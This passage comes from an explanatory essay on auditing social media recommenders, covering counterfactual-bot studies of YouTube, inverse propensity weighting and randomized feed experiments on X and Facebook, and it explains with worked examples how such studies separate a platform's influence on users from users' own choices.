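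Calling some preference changes "natural" implies a value judgment. A random feed reflects whatever people upload. If most uploads are celebrity gossip, a growing taste for gossip counts as natural, while an interest in chemistry prompted by a recommender counts as a deviation. Even in the simulation, the random feed changed people's preferences, towards the region opposite the one the two recommenders favoured. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which changes are good. They call the natural ones "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and accept that the measure will penalize some harmless recommenders. A large $D$ therefore seems a good reason to investigate a recommender, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is bad.

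### Four bots with the same past

An ordinary sock-puppet audit records what a recommender offers, but not what a real user would have watched without following the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate both, to find out how much partisan viewing on YouTube comes from its recommendations and how much from the viewers.

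The researchers started with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers cut these viewers' records into 24,871 histories of 120 videos each and gave every video a partisan score based on its channel. They sorted the histories by the first 60 videos only, so that later viewing couldn't influence the selection.

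They then picked 125 "focal users", 32 with almost entirely centrist viewing and 93 from the far-right group. The far-right group made up only 1.12% of all viewing histories, so the sample deliberately overrepresents it. Each focal user is one viewing history, and some of these histories belong to the same person.

For each focal user, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same evidence about all four. For the next 60 videos, each bot followed a different rule:

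- The control bot kept watching what the real user had watched.
- The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts, so the researchers repeated the experiment, on average 2.61 times per focal user. This produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos. They then defined the user's preference by subtraction:

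$$\hat y^{\text{pref}}=y^{\text{control}}-y^{\text{alg}}$$

The first term on the right is the partisan score of what the control bot watched, and the second is the score of what a rule-following bot watched. If the control bot averages 0.15 and the "up next" bot 0.05, the estimated preference is 0.10, meaning that the videos the user watched were more partisan than those the recommender would have supplied. A negative result would mean that they were less partisan.

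Under all three rules, following recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real users' own. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos and small for centrists. In a regression on each user's first 60 videos, the starting gap was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video in the history widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. For someone whose first 60 videos were half far-right and half centrist, the predicted "up next" gap was roughly 0.09, or a little over one standard deviation. Individual cases varied a great deal, and the regression explained at most 7% of the variation.

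The gap stayed the same over the 60 videos, which is evidence against a rabbit hole in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to a centrist user's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos were still appearing there after 90. Extending the far-right history to 120 videos did not change how quickly the sidebar adjusted, but it made the homepage adjust more slowly.

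### What the subtraction counts as preference

The subtraction attributes to the user everything that the rule-following bots don't reproduce. But real users had already been clicking on recommendations, which may have formed some of their tastes. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) models a user's ratings as depending on their initial preferences and their history with the recommender. If that is right, the control bot's videos reflect the recommender's past influence as well as the user's initial preferences. If YouTube had turned someone into a fan of far-right channels in 2020, the experiment would count the result as their own preference.

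The rules for choosing videos also affect the estimated preference. Suppose the sidebar always offers 27 centrist videos with a score of 0 and 3 far-right ones with a score of 0.3. A bot that picks at random averages 0.03. A user who always picks a far-right video averages 0.3, so the estimated preference is 0.27, although the recommender supplied every video this user watched. If the sidebar hadn't offered those three videos, the user would have had to look for them. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people who passively followed YouTube's recommendations would have seen less partisan material than heavy partisan viewers chose. It doesn't show what those viewers would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

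Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. The panel excluded phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The bots also ran in early 2023, after YouTube made major changes to its recommender in 2019, so the results don't refute complaints about the earlier version. The recommender may well have changed again since. The replication study *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits reproduced poorly and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

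Other research supports parts of the result. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study by Le Merrer and colleagues, who also found that YouTube's recommender may stop reflecting a user's earlier preferences after enough new activity. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, real people chose from altered YouTube recommendations, which avoids the problem of bots that choose by rule. The finding may not apply to other platforms. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that YouTube users mostly choose their next video themselves, whereas TikTok users can influence it only indirectly.

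*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of forgetting on three Chinese platforms. The researchers trained AI agents on the viewing records of two real users. Each agent watched 400 videos as its user would, then 400 with the habits reversed, lingering on what it would have skipped. The researchers scored how much the mix of topics changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. Bilibili scored 0.34 for one user and 0.27 for the other, while Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, scored 0.29 and 0.11. Apart from the tiny sample, the main weakness is that no control agent kept its original habits throughout, so some of the change may be ordinary drift.

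Researchers can also keep the user's behaviour fixed and change what the platform knows about them. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 AI agents on X in November 2024. Each agent had one of 14 personas, and copies of the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. These signals made almost no difference on average, but within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance, and they went in different directions. Copies that see different posts will also like different posts, so the design keeps constant only the rule the agents follow, not their actual behaviour.

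### Estimating clicks from a platform's own logs

A platform can find out without bots what another ranker would have shown, by logging all the candidate posts for each visit, with the data its models use, and running the other ranker on them later. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) calls this counterfactual reconstruction. It recommends checking the method by reconstructing the current ranker's output and seeing whether it matches what users were actually shown.

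This doesn't reveal how users would have reacted to posts they never saw. Inverse propensity weighting estimates that from the reactions they did have. The propensity is the probability with which the old ranker showed an item. The method gives more weight to events that the new ranker would make more common, and less to those it would make rarer:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

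The log contains $n$ showings. In showing $i$, a user with characteristics $x_i$ saw item $a_i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the new ranker's probability of showing that item to that user, divided by the old ranker's probability of doing so.

Suppose the old ranker showed outrage 80% of the time, with a click rate of 10%, and plain posts 20% of the time, with a click rate of 5%. The new ranker would reverse the shares. In 1,000 logged showings:

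| | Showings | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 800 | 80 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20 |
| Plain | 200 | 10 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | | 60 |

The estimate for the new ranker is 60 clicks in 1,000, or 6%, compared with 9% for the old one. In this simple case, averaging the two click rates using the new shares gives the same answer. The weights are needed when a ranker treats users differently. If it showed outrage mainly to people who enjoy it, the 10% click rate would be a poor estimate for everyone else. Using each user's own probabilities corrects for this, as long as $x_i$ includes everything the ranker used to tell users apart.

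### Removing one term from the score

If the new ranker is the old one with a single term removed, comparing the two gives an estimate of what that term contributes. In the earlier scoring example, likes supplied 40 of the ordinary post's 100 points and 20 of the angry post's 150, and comments supplied the rest. If the platform picks one of the two posts at random, in proportion to their scores, it shows the angry post 60% of the time. Without the comment term, the scores are 40 and 20, and it shows the angry post a third of the time.

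The logs can then show how removing the comment term would change other outcomes, such as how often users hide posts. Suppose that in 1,000 showings, users hid 30 of the 600 angry posts and 4 of the 400 ordinary ones, or 3.4% overall. The weights are 0.33/0.6 ≈ 0.56 for angry posts and 0.67/0.4 ≈ 1.67 for ordinary ones, so the estimated hide rate without the comment term is about 2.3%.

Outsiders don't have such logs, but they can sometimes rebuild the ranker. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, used the code that X published in March 2023, when a predicted reply counted 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. They fitted a model of users to tweets about the 2024 election, then simulated how tweets would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce exposure to tweets linking to unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it.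 Holding a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced that exposure substantially, without reducing engagement.

Li and Gao argue that adding likes and replies together lets many quick likes make up for missing replies. In their data, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets from unreliable sources and 46% of the engagement with tweets from reliable ones. Unlike a bot audit, their simulation can isolate one part of the ranker, but its results depend on how closely the simulated users behave like real ones. Treating replies as a sign of thought also seems risky, because anger can prompt replies too.

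### Where logs stop being useful

Inverse propensity weighting requires the old ranker's probability of showing each item, recorded at the time. If the true probability was 20% and the log has 10%, the item's weight is twice what it should be. Very small probabilities can make the estimate unreliable even when they are logged correctly. If the old ranker showed an item once in 1,000 visits and the new one would show it in half of them, the item's weight is 500, so one accidental click counts as 500.

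Reweighting can't estimate how users would have reacted to a kind of item the old ranker never showed them, such as a plain post, because the logs contain no reactions to it. Many rankers sort by score, which gives most alternatives zero probability of being shown. A platform that wants to use reweighting therefore has to add some randomness to its ranking first.

The method also doesn't capture how users and writers would adapt to the new ranker over time. The 5% click rate for plain posts in the example came from people whose feed was 80% outrage. After six months with the new ranker, they might be calmer and click on plain posts 8% of the time, or they might have left. Stray and colleagues note that users took three to six months to adjust in some experiments, and that when Facebook reduced the reach of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational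 posts about crime.

In principle, one could reweight whole histories instead of single showings, but then the weights of the showings multiply. If the old ranker showed someone ten plain posts in a row, that history would have a weight of $4^{10}$, which is over a million. Such a run would occur only about once in ten million tries. The logs are therefore least likely to contain the histories needed to measure how a calmer feed changes people.

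Within these limits, the methods can separate the system's contribution from the user's, but they can't show whether an effect was intended, because the calculation is the same either way. For example, removing a ranker's term for users' expected later reactions might show that the term pushes angry posts up the feed. The result would be the same whether the ranker had learned that anger makes people react more later or only that people who like angry posts tend to come back.

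YouTube's moderating influence on far-right viewers is just as ambiguous. The company said its changes in 2019 cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%, so its staff may have intended the influence that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found. Or the recommender may have steered these viewers towards the centre only because moderate videos are more plentiful and get more clicks. The four bots' trajectories would have been the same in either case.

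## Randomized experiments on real users' feeds

Bots can record what a feed shows, but researchers have to study real users to measure whether it changes people's opinions. Comparing people who already use different feeds isn't enough. Suppose 30% of a platform's algorithmic-feed users are hostile to the other party, compared with 22% of its chronological-feed users. The algorithm may have made some users hostile, or people who were already hostile may be more likely to choose the algorithmic feed.

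Random assignment removes the second possibility. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups start with about the same mix of people, so any later difference between them comes from the feed or from chance. In symbols:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=0]$$

$Y(1)$ is a person's attitude after using the algorithmic feed, and $Y(0)$ is the same person's attitude after using the chronological one. Only one of these outcomes can occur for each person, so researchers never observe the left-hand side. They observe the right-hand side, the difference between the average attitudes of people assigned to the algorithmic feed ($T=1$) and people assigned to the chronological feed ($T=0$). The two sides are equal if the assignment is random and one person's feed doesn't affect another person's attitude, but the second condition is doubtful on a social network.

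### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this option to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Surveys before and after this period were completed by 4,965 people. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

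Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. One switched 580 users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed and kept 626 on the chronological feed. The other switched 1,841 users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed and kept 1,918 on the algorithmic feed.

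| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize Republican policy issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

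Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points and 0.8 to 10.2 points. The evidence is stronger for an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (P = 0.004). The change seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents.

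Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. A small sample can't explain this, because this part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other. A rough calculation from the published P value gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the original shift.

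Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization, which is how much colder people feel towards the other party than towards their own.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the effect. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The algorithmic feed contained fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11% versus 27%) and more from political activists (27% versus 22%). It also contained more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and slightly more liberal posts (33% versus 32%). People therefore became more conservative on a feed where liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones.

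People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not more liberal ones. People who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feed still showed them posts from accounts the algorithm may have introduced them to.

To isolate the effect of these new follows, the researchers looked at participants' chronological feeds, which depend only on whom a person follows. The share of posts from conservative accounts in this feed was 9 percentage points higher in the group that had switched the algorithm on than in the group that had stayed chronological. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. The algorithm had therefore changed even the feed people would see with it turned off, as past favouritism did in Lum and Lazovich's simulation.

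This explains the asymmetry well, but the experiment doesn't fully test the explanation. Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both follows and opinions, but not that the new follows changed the opinions, because the follows weren't randomly assigned. Opinions might also take longer than seven weeks to fade. No group had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have tested whether the changes in opinion lasted in the same people.

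The asymmetry might also arise because users chose their initial feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still explain it. For instance, people who want control over what they read might pick the chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it.

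This caveat limits whom the result describes, but it doesn't undermine the effect of switching on, since the chronological users who switched were chosen at random. The 4.7 and 5.5 points are effects on a minority who had opted out of the default. Most people on X probably first used the algorithm when they joined, and any change it caused in them was over before the first survey. The table fits this possibility, because after seven weeks of the algorithm the chronological users had about the same percentages as its long-time users. But the two groups are different kinds of people, so the match may be a coincidence.

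### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment of this type found no effect on attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds of a random group of consenting users with chronological ones. The change lasted three months during the 2020 US presidential election, from 24 September to 23 December.

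*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with chronological feeds liked, shared and commented less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or participation.

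Two related experiments also found large changes in exposure but none in attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 randomly chosen Facebook users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports the other, which reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people. None of its eight preregistered attitude measures changed.

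The X results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. The Meta chronological-feed experiment only switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. If Facebook's algorithm had already shaped people's opinions and their choice of pages and groups, three months without it might not have undone that. Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments have found some political effects when people leave a platform altogether and so lose the accounts they follow. Deactivating Facebook reduced polarization in 2018. In 2020, it reduced net votes for Trump, although that result missed the researchers' preregistered significance threshold.

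The two platforms also differed in other ways, so Facebook's ranking may really have had little effect on attitudes, as the Meta result suggests. Nobody can now switch the 2020 algorithm on for people who had never used it. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, calls the study "already historical", partly because Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in summer 2021, under pressure from TikTok.

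### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's algorithm was not running as it normally does during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the vote. The 2023 paper did not report these changes, although they altered the feed used as the control condition.

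Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset to study news views across Facebook. From election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021, the share of these views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed.

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. In the experiment, the fraction of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, so for every 100 such posts in the chronological feed there were 59 in the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of these posts from the algorithmic feed throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer.

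The true correction is uncertain because the lower level of untrustworthy views covers only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. The measures also differ, as Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated reports against them and Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news sites. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge these differences and add that a surge in election misinformation might have hidden a larger effect of the changes.

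Guess and colleagues partly answer such worries in their own paper, where they caution that comparing the usual ranking with a different alternative might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues find this caveat insufficient because it concerns the feed that replaced the algorithm, whereas the algorithm itself changed partway through the experiment. Both points seem right. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the feeds people had that autumn, but the result is a poor guide to the effects of Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

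If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, it may have differed too little from the chronological feed to affect anyone's opinions. The lack of an effect on attitudes is therefore weaker evidence about the normal algorithm than it first appeared. The experiment on X has the same weakness, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, because a platform can change its ranking during a study without telling the researchers.

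### Changing one ingredient

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content. If incivility and untrustworthy content both make people more hostile, replacing some of one with the other might leave average hostility unchanged.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed just one kind of content. Participants installed a browser extension that took about three seconds to intercept and reorder their algorithmic feed on X before they saw it. This design doesn't need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

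A language model scored every political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the reader's politics. Both experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for three days and altered for seven.

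People rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | −91.2% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these two-degree changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity, but the study can't show that the changes last. In short surveys inside the feed, users also reported about 4 to 5 points less anger and sadness, out of 100, when the extension pushed hostile posts down, and more by similar amounts when it added them. These effects were no longer significant in the survey afterwards.

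The results are more convincing because increasing and decreasing exposure to the same kind of post moved warmth in opposite directions. Participants also probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said the extension had no effect on their experience. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, participants knew which feed they were on.

The two studies also disagree less than they seem to about affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed as a whole with a chronological feed, while Piccardi and colleagues tested one component of the algorithmic feed. That component can make people colder towards the other party even if the whole feed doesn't, for instance because the algorithm also shows more entertainment.

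Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish that X gains nothing by making users hostile, which would count against learned influence. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in the control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. A recommender with hundreds of millions of users could detect a much smaller gain.

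### When the control group's feed changes too

All these comparisons assume that one person's feed does not affect anyone else. Researchers call such an effect interference. It can arise in a recommender because the system learns from all users' reactions, so an experiment on some users can change what the others see.

Luo and colleagues studied a sleep-reminder campaign that raised late-night use by 14.75%. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the campaign gave celebrities' bedtime messages a small ranking bonus in the feeds of a random 10% of the service's users. The bonus stopped after a user had received one such video, so it changed at most one recommendation in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher among users whose feeds had included the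 bonus.

Most people assigned to the campaign never saw a reminder. The video reached 18.48% of them and 2.26% of the control group, so the assignment changed exposure for about 16.2%. To estimate the effect on those people, the researchers divided the average difference in use by the difference in exposure:

$$\frac{0.0574}{0.1622}\approx 0.354$$

Both effects are measured in standard deviations of night-time use. Luo and colleagues estimate the effect on people the campaign reached at 93% of average night-time use. That percentage probably exaggerates how much these people changed, because the average includes the third of the sample who never opened the app at night. Anyone reached by a late-night video already used the app at night, and so started from a higher level.

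The recommender appears to have learned from the campaign's data. Over the next eight weeks, the treated users' feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sports, and relatively fewer about news and books. The shift was largest for categories that celebrity fans had been watching before the experiment. Users also watched more of what the service recommended in almost every category, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better choices of individual videos. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the bedtime message and everything the recommender learned from the response to it. A platform could separate the two effects by excluding a random half of the treated users' reactions from training.

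Interference occurs because the recommender shares parts of its model across users. If it learns from treated users that certain videos hold people's attention at night, it may recommend those videos to the control group too. Suppose people would use the app for 20 minutes a night without the campaign. With the campaign, treated users rise to 24 minutes and, through the shared model, control users rise to 21. The true effect on treated users is 4 minutes, but the measured difference between the groups is 3.

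Luo and colleagues conclude that their estimates are lower bounds. They think the bias is small because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each user's own history has the largest influence on the feed. But interference can also exaggerate an effect. If a platform boosts some writers for treated users, drawing attention away from other writers, the control group's feed may change in the opposite direction.

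Users can also affect one another directly. In the Meta experiment, someone with a chronological feed still read posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, and Guess and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for their result. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment also leaves out "general equilibrium" effects, such as ranking algorithms changing what people post.

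This omission could be large. Suppose that switching a whole country to chronological feeds would reduce hostility by 10 points, 2 because people see different posts and 8 because writers stop producing outrage once it no longer spreads. An experiment that switches 1% of users would measure only the 2 points from seeing different posts, since almost all of the writers' audience would still have the old feed.

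*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) contrasts randomized experiments, which often find small effects or none, with studies of natural variation, which fairly consistently link social media to polarization, hate crime and lower trust. It argues that randomized experiments suit outcomes that each person experiences independently better than outcomes of a whole society, such as polarization. That may explain part of the difference in findings, but studies of natural variation also rest on assumptions that random assignment makes unnecessary. Randomizing whole regions or groups of friends would capture more of the shared effects but leave far fewer units to compare.

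### An effect without a reason

The designs differ in what they exclude.

| What the experimenters changed | What a difference between the groups excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed (X, Facebook and Instagram) | That the two groups already differed in their opinions | Which part of the feed changed people, and why the algorithm ranks as it does |
| One kind of post (the browser extension) | The same, and that some unrelated feature of the feed was responsible | Why the platform's own ranking shows so many of these posts |
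| A bonus for one video (the sleep campaign) | That the treated users were already staying up later | Whether the video, the retrained recommender or both kept them up |

Random assignment rules out only part of the user-choice explanation. The shift toward conservatism among people who switched to X's algorithm can't be explained by conservatives being more likely to choose it. But the posts they saw may have ranked highly because other users liked them and conservative activists wrote many of them.

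A deliberate tilt by the operator, influence the algorithm has learned to exert, and a side effect of engagement optimization can all change attitudes by the same amount. If each made a platform's users 5 percentage points more likely to hold some opinion, an experiment that randomly assigned users to the platform's algorithm or a chronological feed would show a 5-point effect in all three cases.

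An experimenter would have to randomize something inside the ranker to separate the three. One group could get the ranking without a multiplier that staff had added, and another could get a recommender trained only on the next reaction. If the effect disappeared in the first group, the multiplier caused it, but staff might have added the multiplier for another reason, such as promoting paying subscribers.

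Expert interpretations of the X experiment go beyond what its design can show. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. This is plausible, since posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. But a deliberate boost would also bring posts more views and therefore more likes, so the difference in likes alone can't show whether engagement explains the conservative skew.

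A null result doesn't reveal intent either. An operator may tilt a feed and fail to persuade anyone, so the Meta experiment could not have shown that the company didn't try. A null result is more relevant to learned influence, because a system gains nothing from learning to target attitudes it can't change. But it rules out little, even about learned influence, if users' attitudes had already changed years before the experiment began.

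The sleep campaign had the opposite effect from the operator's stated aim. An outsider who had only the experiment's results would see that the company changed its ranking at night and kept people awake, and might reasonably conclude that it did so deliberately.

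## Does engagement account for the skew, or did someone choose it?

When a feed shows one side's political posts more often, the company can reply that its ranker follows engagement and that people react more to those posts. Someone with access to the platform's logs can check this by comparing posts from the two sides that the ranker expected to do equally well. If engagement accounts for the whole skew, then

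$$P(\text{shown}\mid e,\ \text{left})=P(\text{shown}\mid e,\ \text{right})$$

at every level of predicted engagement $e$. Any gap between posts with the same $e$ is a residual, a part of the skew that predicted engagement doesn't explain.

Suppose a ranker considers 1,000 right-leaning posts and 1,000 left-leaning posts. Predicted engagement is high for 600 of the right-leaning posts and 300 of the left-leaning ones. The last two columns show what happens to the right-leaning posts without a boost and with one.

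| Predicted engagement | Left-leaning posts shown | Right-leaning posts shown, no boost | Right-leaning posts shown, boosted by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 of 300 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 156 of 600 (26%) |
| Low | 35 of 700 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| All | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) |

The totals favour the right in both cases, by a factor of about 1.5 without the boost and 1.9 with it. Without the boost, left-leaning and right-leaning posts in the same row are equally likely to appear, so engagement explains the whole skew. With it, a right-leaning post is 1.3 times as likely to appear as a left-leaning post with the same prediction.

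The test needs the prediction for every candidate post, including those that nobody saw. It also covers only what happens after the platform chooses its candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that X collects about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the main feed. If an earlier step had dropped most left-leaning posts, those posts would have no predictions and the test would miss them.

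A residual can arise without anyone wanting a political skew. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, the default settings multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow its author, and again by 0.75 if the post is a reply. A reply from someone the reader doesn't follow keeps 56% of its score. If left-leaning users wrote more replies, the reply rule would reduce their reach at equal predicted engagement, even though it ignores politics. An analyst can also match posts on such rules and check whether the residual disappears, but someone still has to ask why the company adopted them.

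A residual of zero doesn't clear the operator either, because staff may have chosen the engagement measure for its tilt. Suppose a typical left-leaning post gets 60 likes and 4 replies per 10,000 showings, and a typical right-leaning post gets 40 likes and 10 replies. If a reply counts as much as a like, the left-leaning post scores 64 points and the right-leaning post scores 50. Counting each reply as ten likes changes the scores to 100 and 140. Staff who wanted to favor right-leaning posts could choose the second formula and apply it equally to every post. The residual would be zero, and only evidence about how they chose the formula could show that the tilt was deliberate.

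Predictions can also carry an old boost forward, as the follow lists did in Lum and Lazovich's simulation. And if a long-horizon system has learned that angrier users react more, its predictions include those later reactions, so the learned influence leaves no residual. The test is mainly good for detecting deliberate adjustments made after the predictions.

### Likes as a measure of appeal

Outsiders don't have the ranker's predictions, so they often use public counts of likes and replies, which rise with exposure. Suppose 2% of viewers like each of two posts, and staff triple the reach of one of them. It gets 600 likes from 30,000 views, while the other gets 200 likes from 10,000. A researcher who adjusts for likes will attribute some or all of the extra reach to the post's popularity, and so will underestimate the boost or miss it entirely.

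Differences in tweet age add to the problem. Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The median tweet in Twitter's algorithmic feed had 744 likes, compared with 39 in the chronological feed. But it was also about 15 hours old, compared with an hour and a half, so it had had about ten times as long to collect likes.

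Adjusting for likes can also make part of a skew look unexplained when engagement accounts for all of it. A like count is a crude measure of how a particular user would react, so posts matched on likes still differ somewhat in how much they engage that user. This problem affects the TikTok audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which the partisan asymmetry survived an adjustment for public engagement. The adjustment may have removed part of a deliberate tilt, or it may have failed to remove all of engagement's effect.

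Reactions per view are a better substitute, because tripling a post's views doesn't by itself change the rate. They are still imperfect, since the ranker determines who sees the post. A boost would normally show a post to less interested people and lower the rate, while a real surge of interest would raise it.

### Hostile posts and angry replies

The best evidence for a side effect of engagement optimization concerns hostility. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The users then rated the tweets in random order. About 11.6% of tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 8.5% in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the algorithmic feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological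 feed.

People also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). After reading the tweets it chose, they felt worse about the opposing political side (by 0.17).

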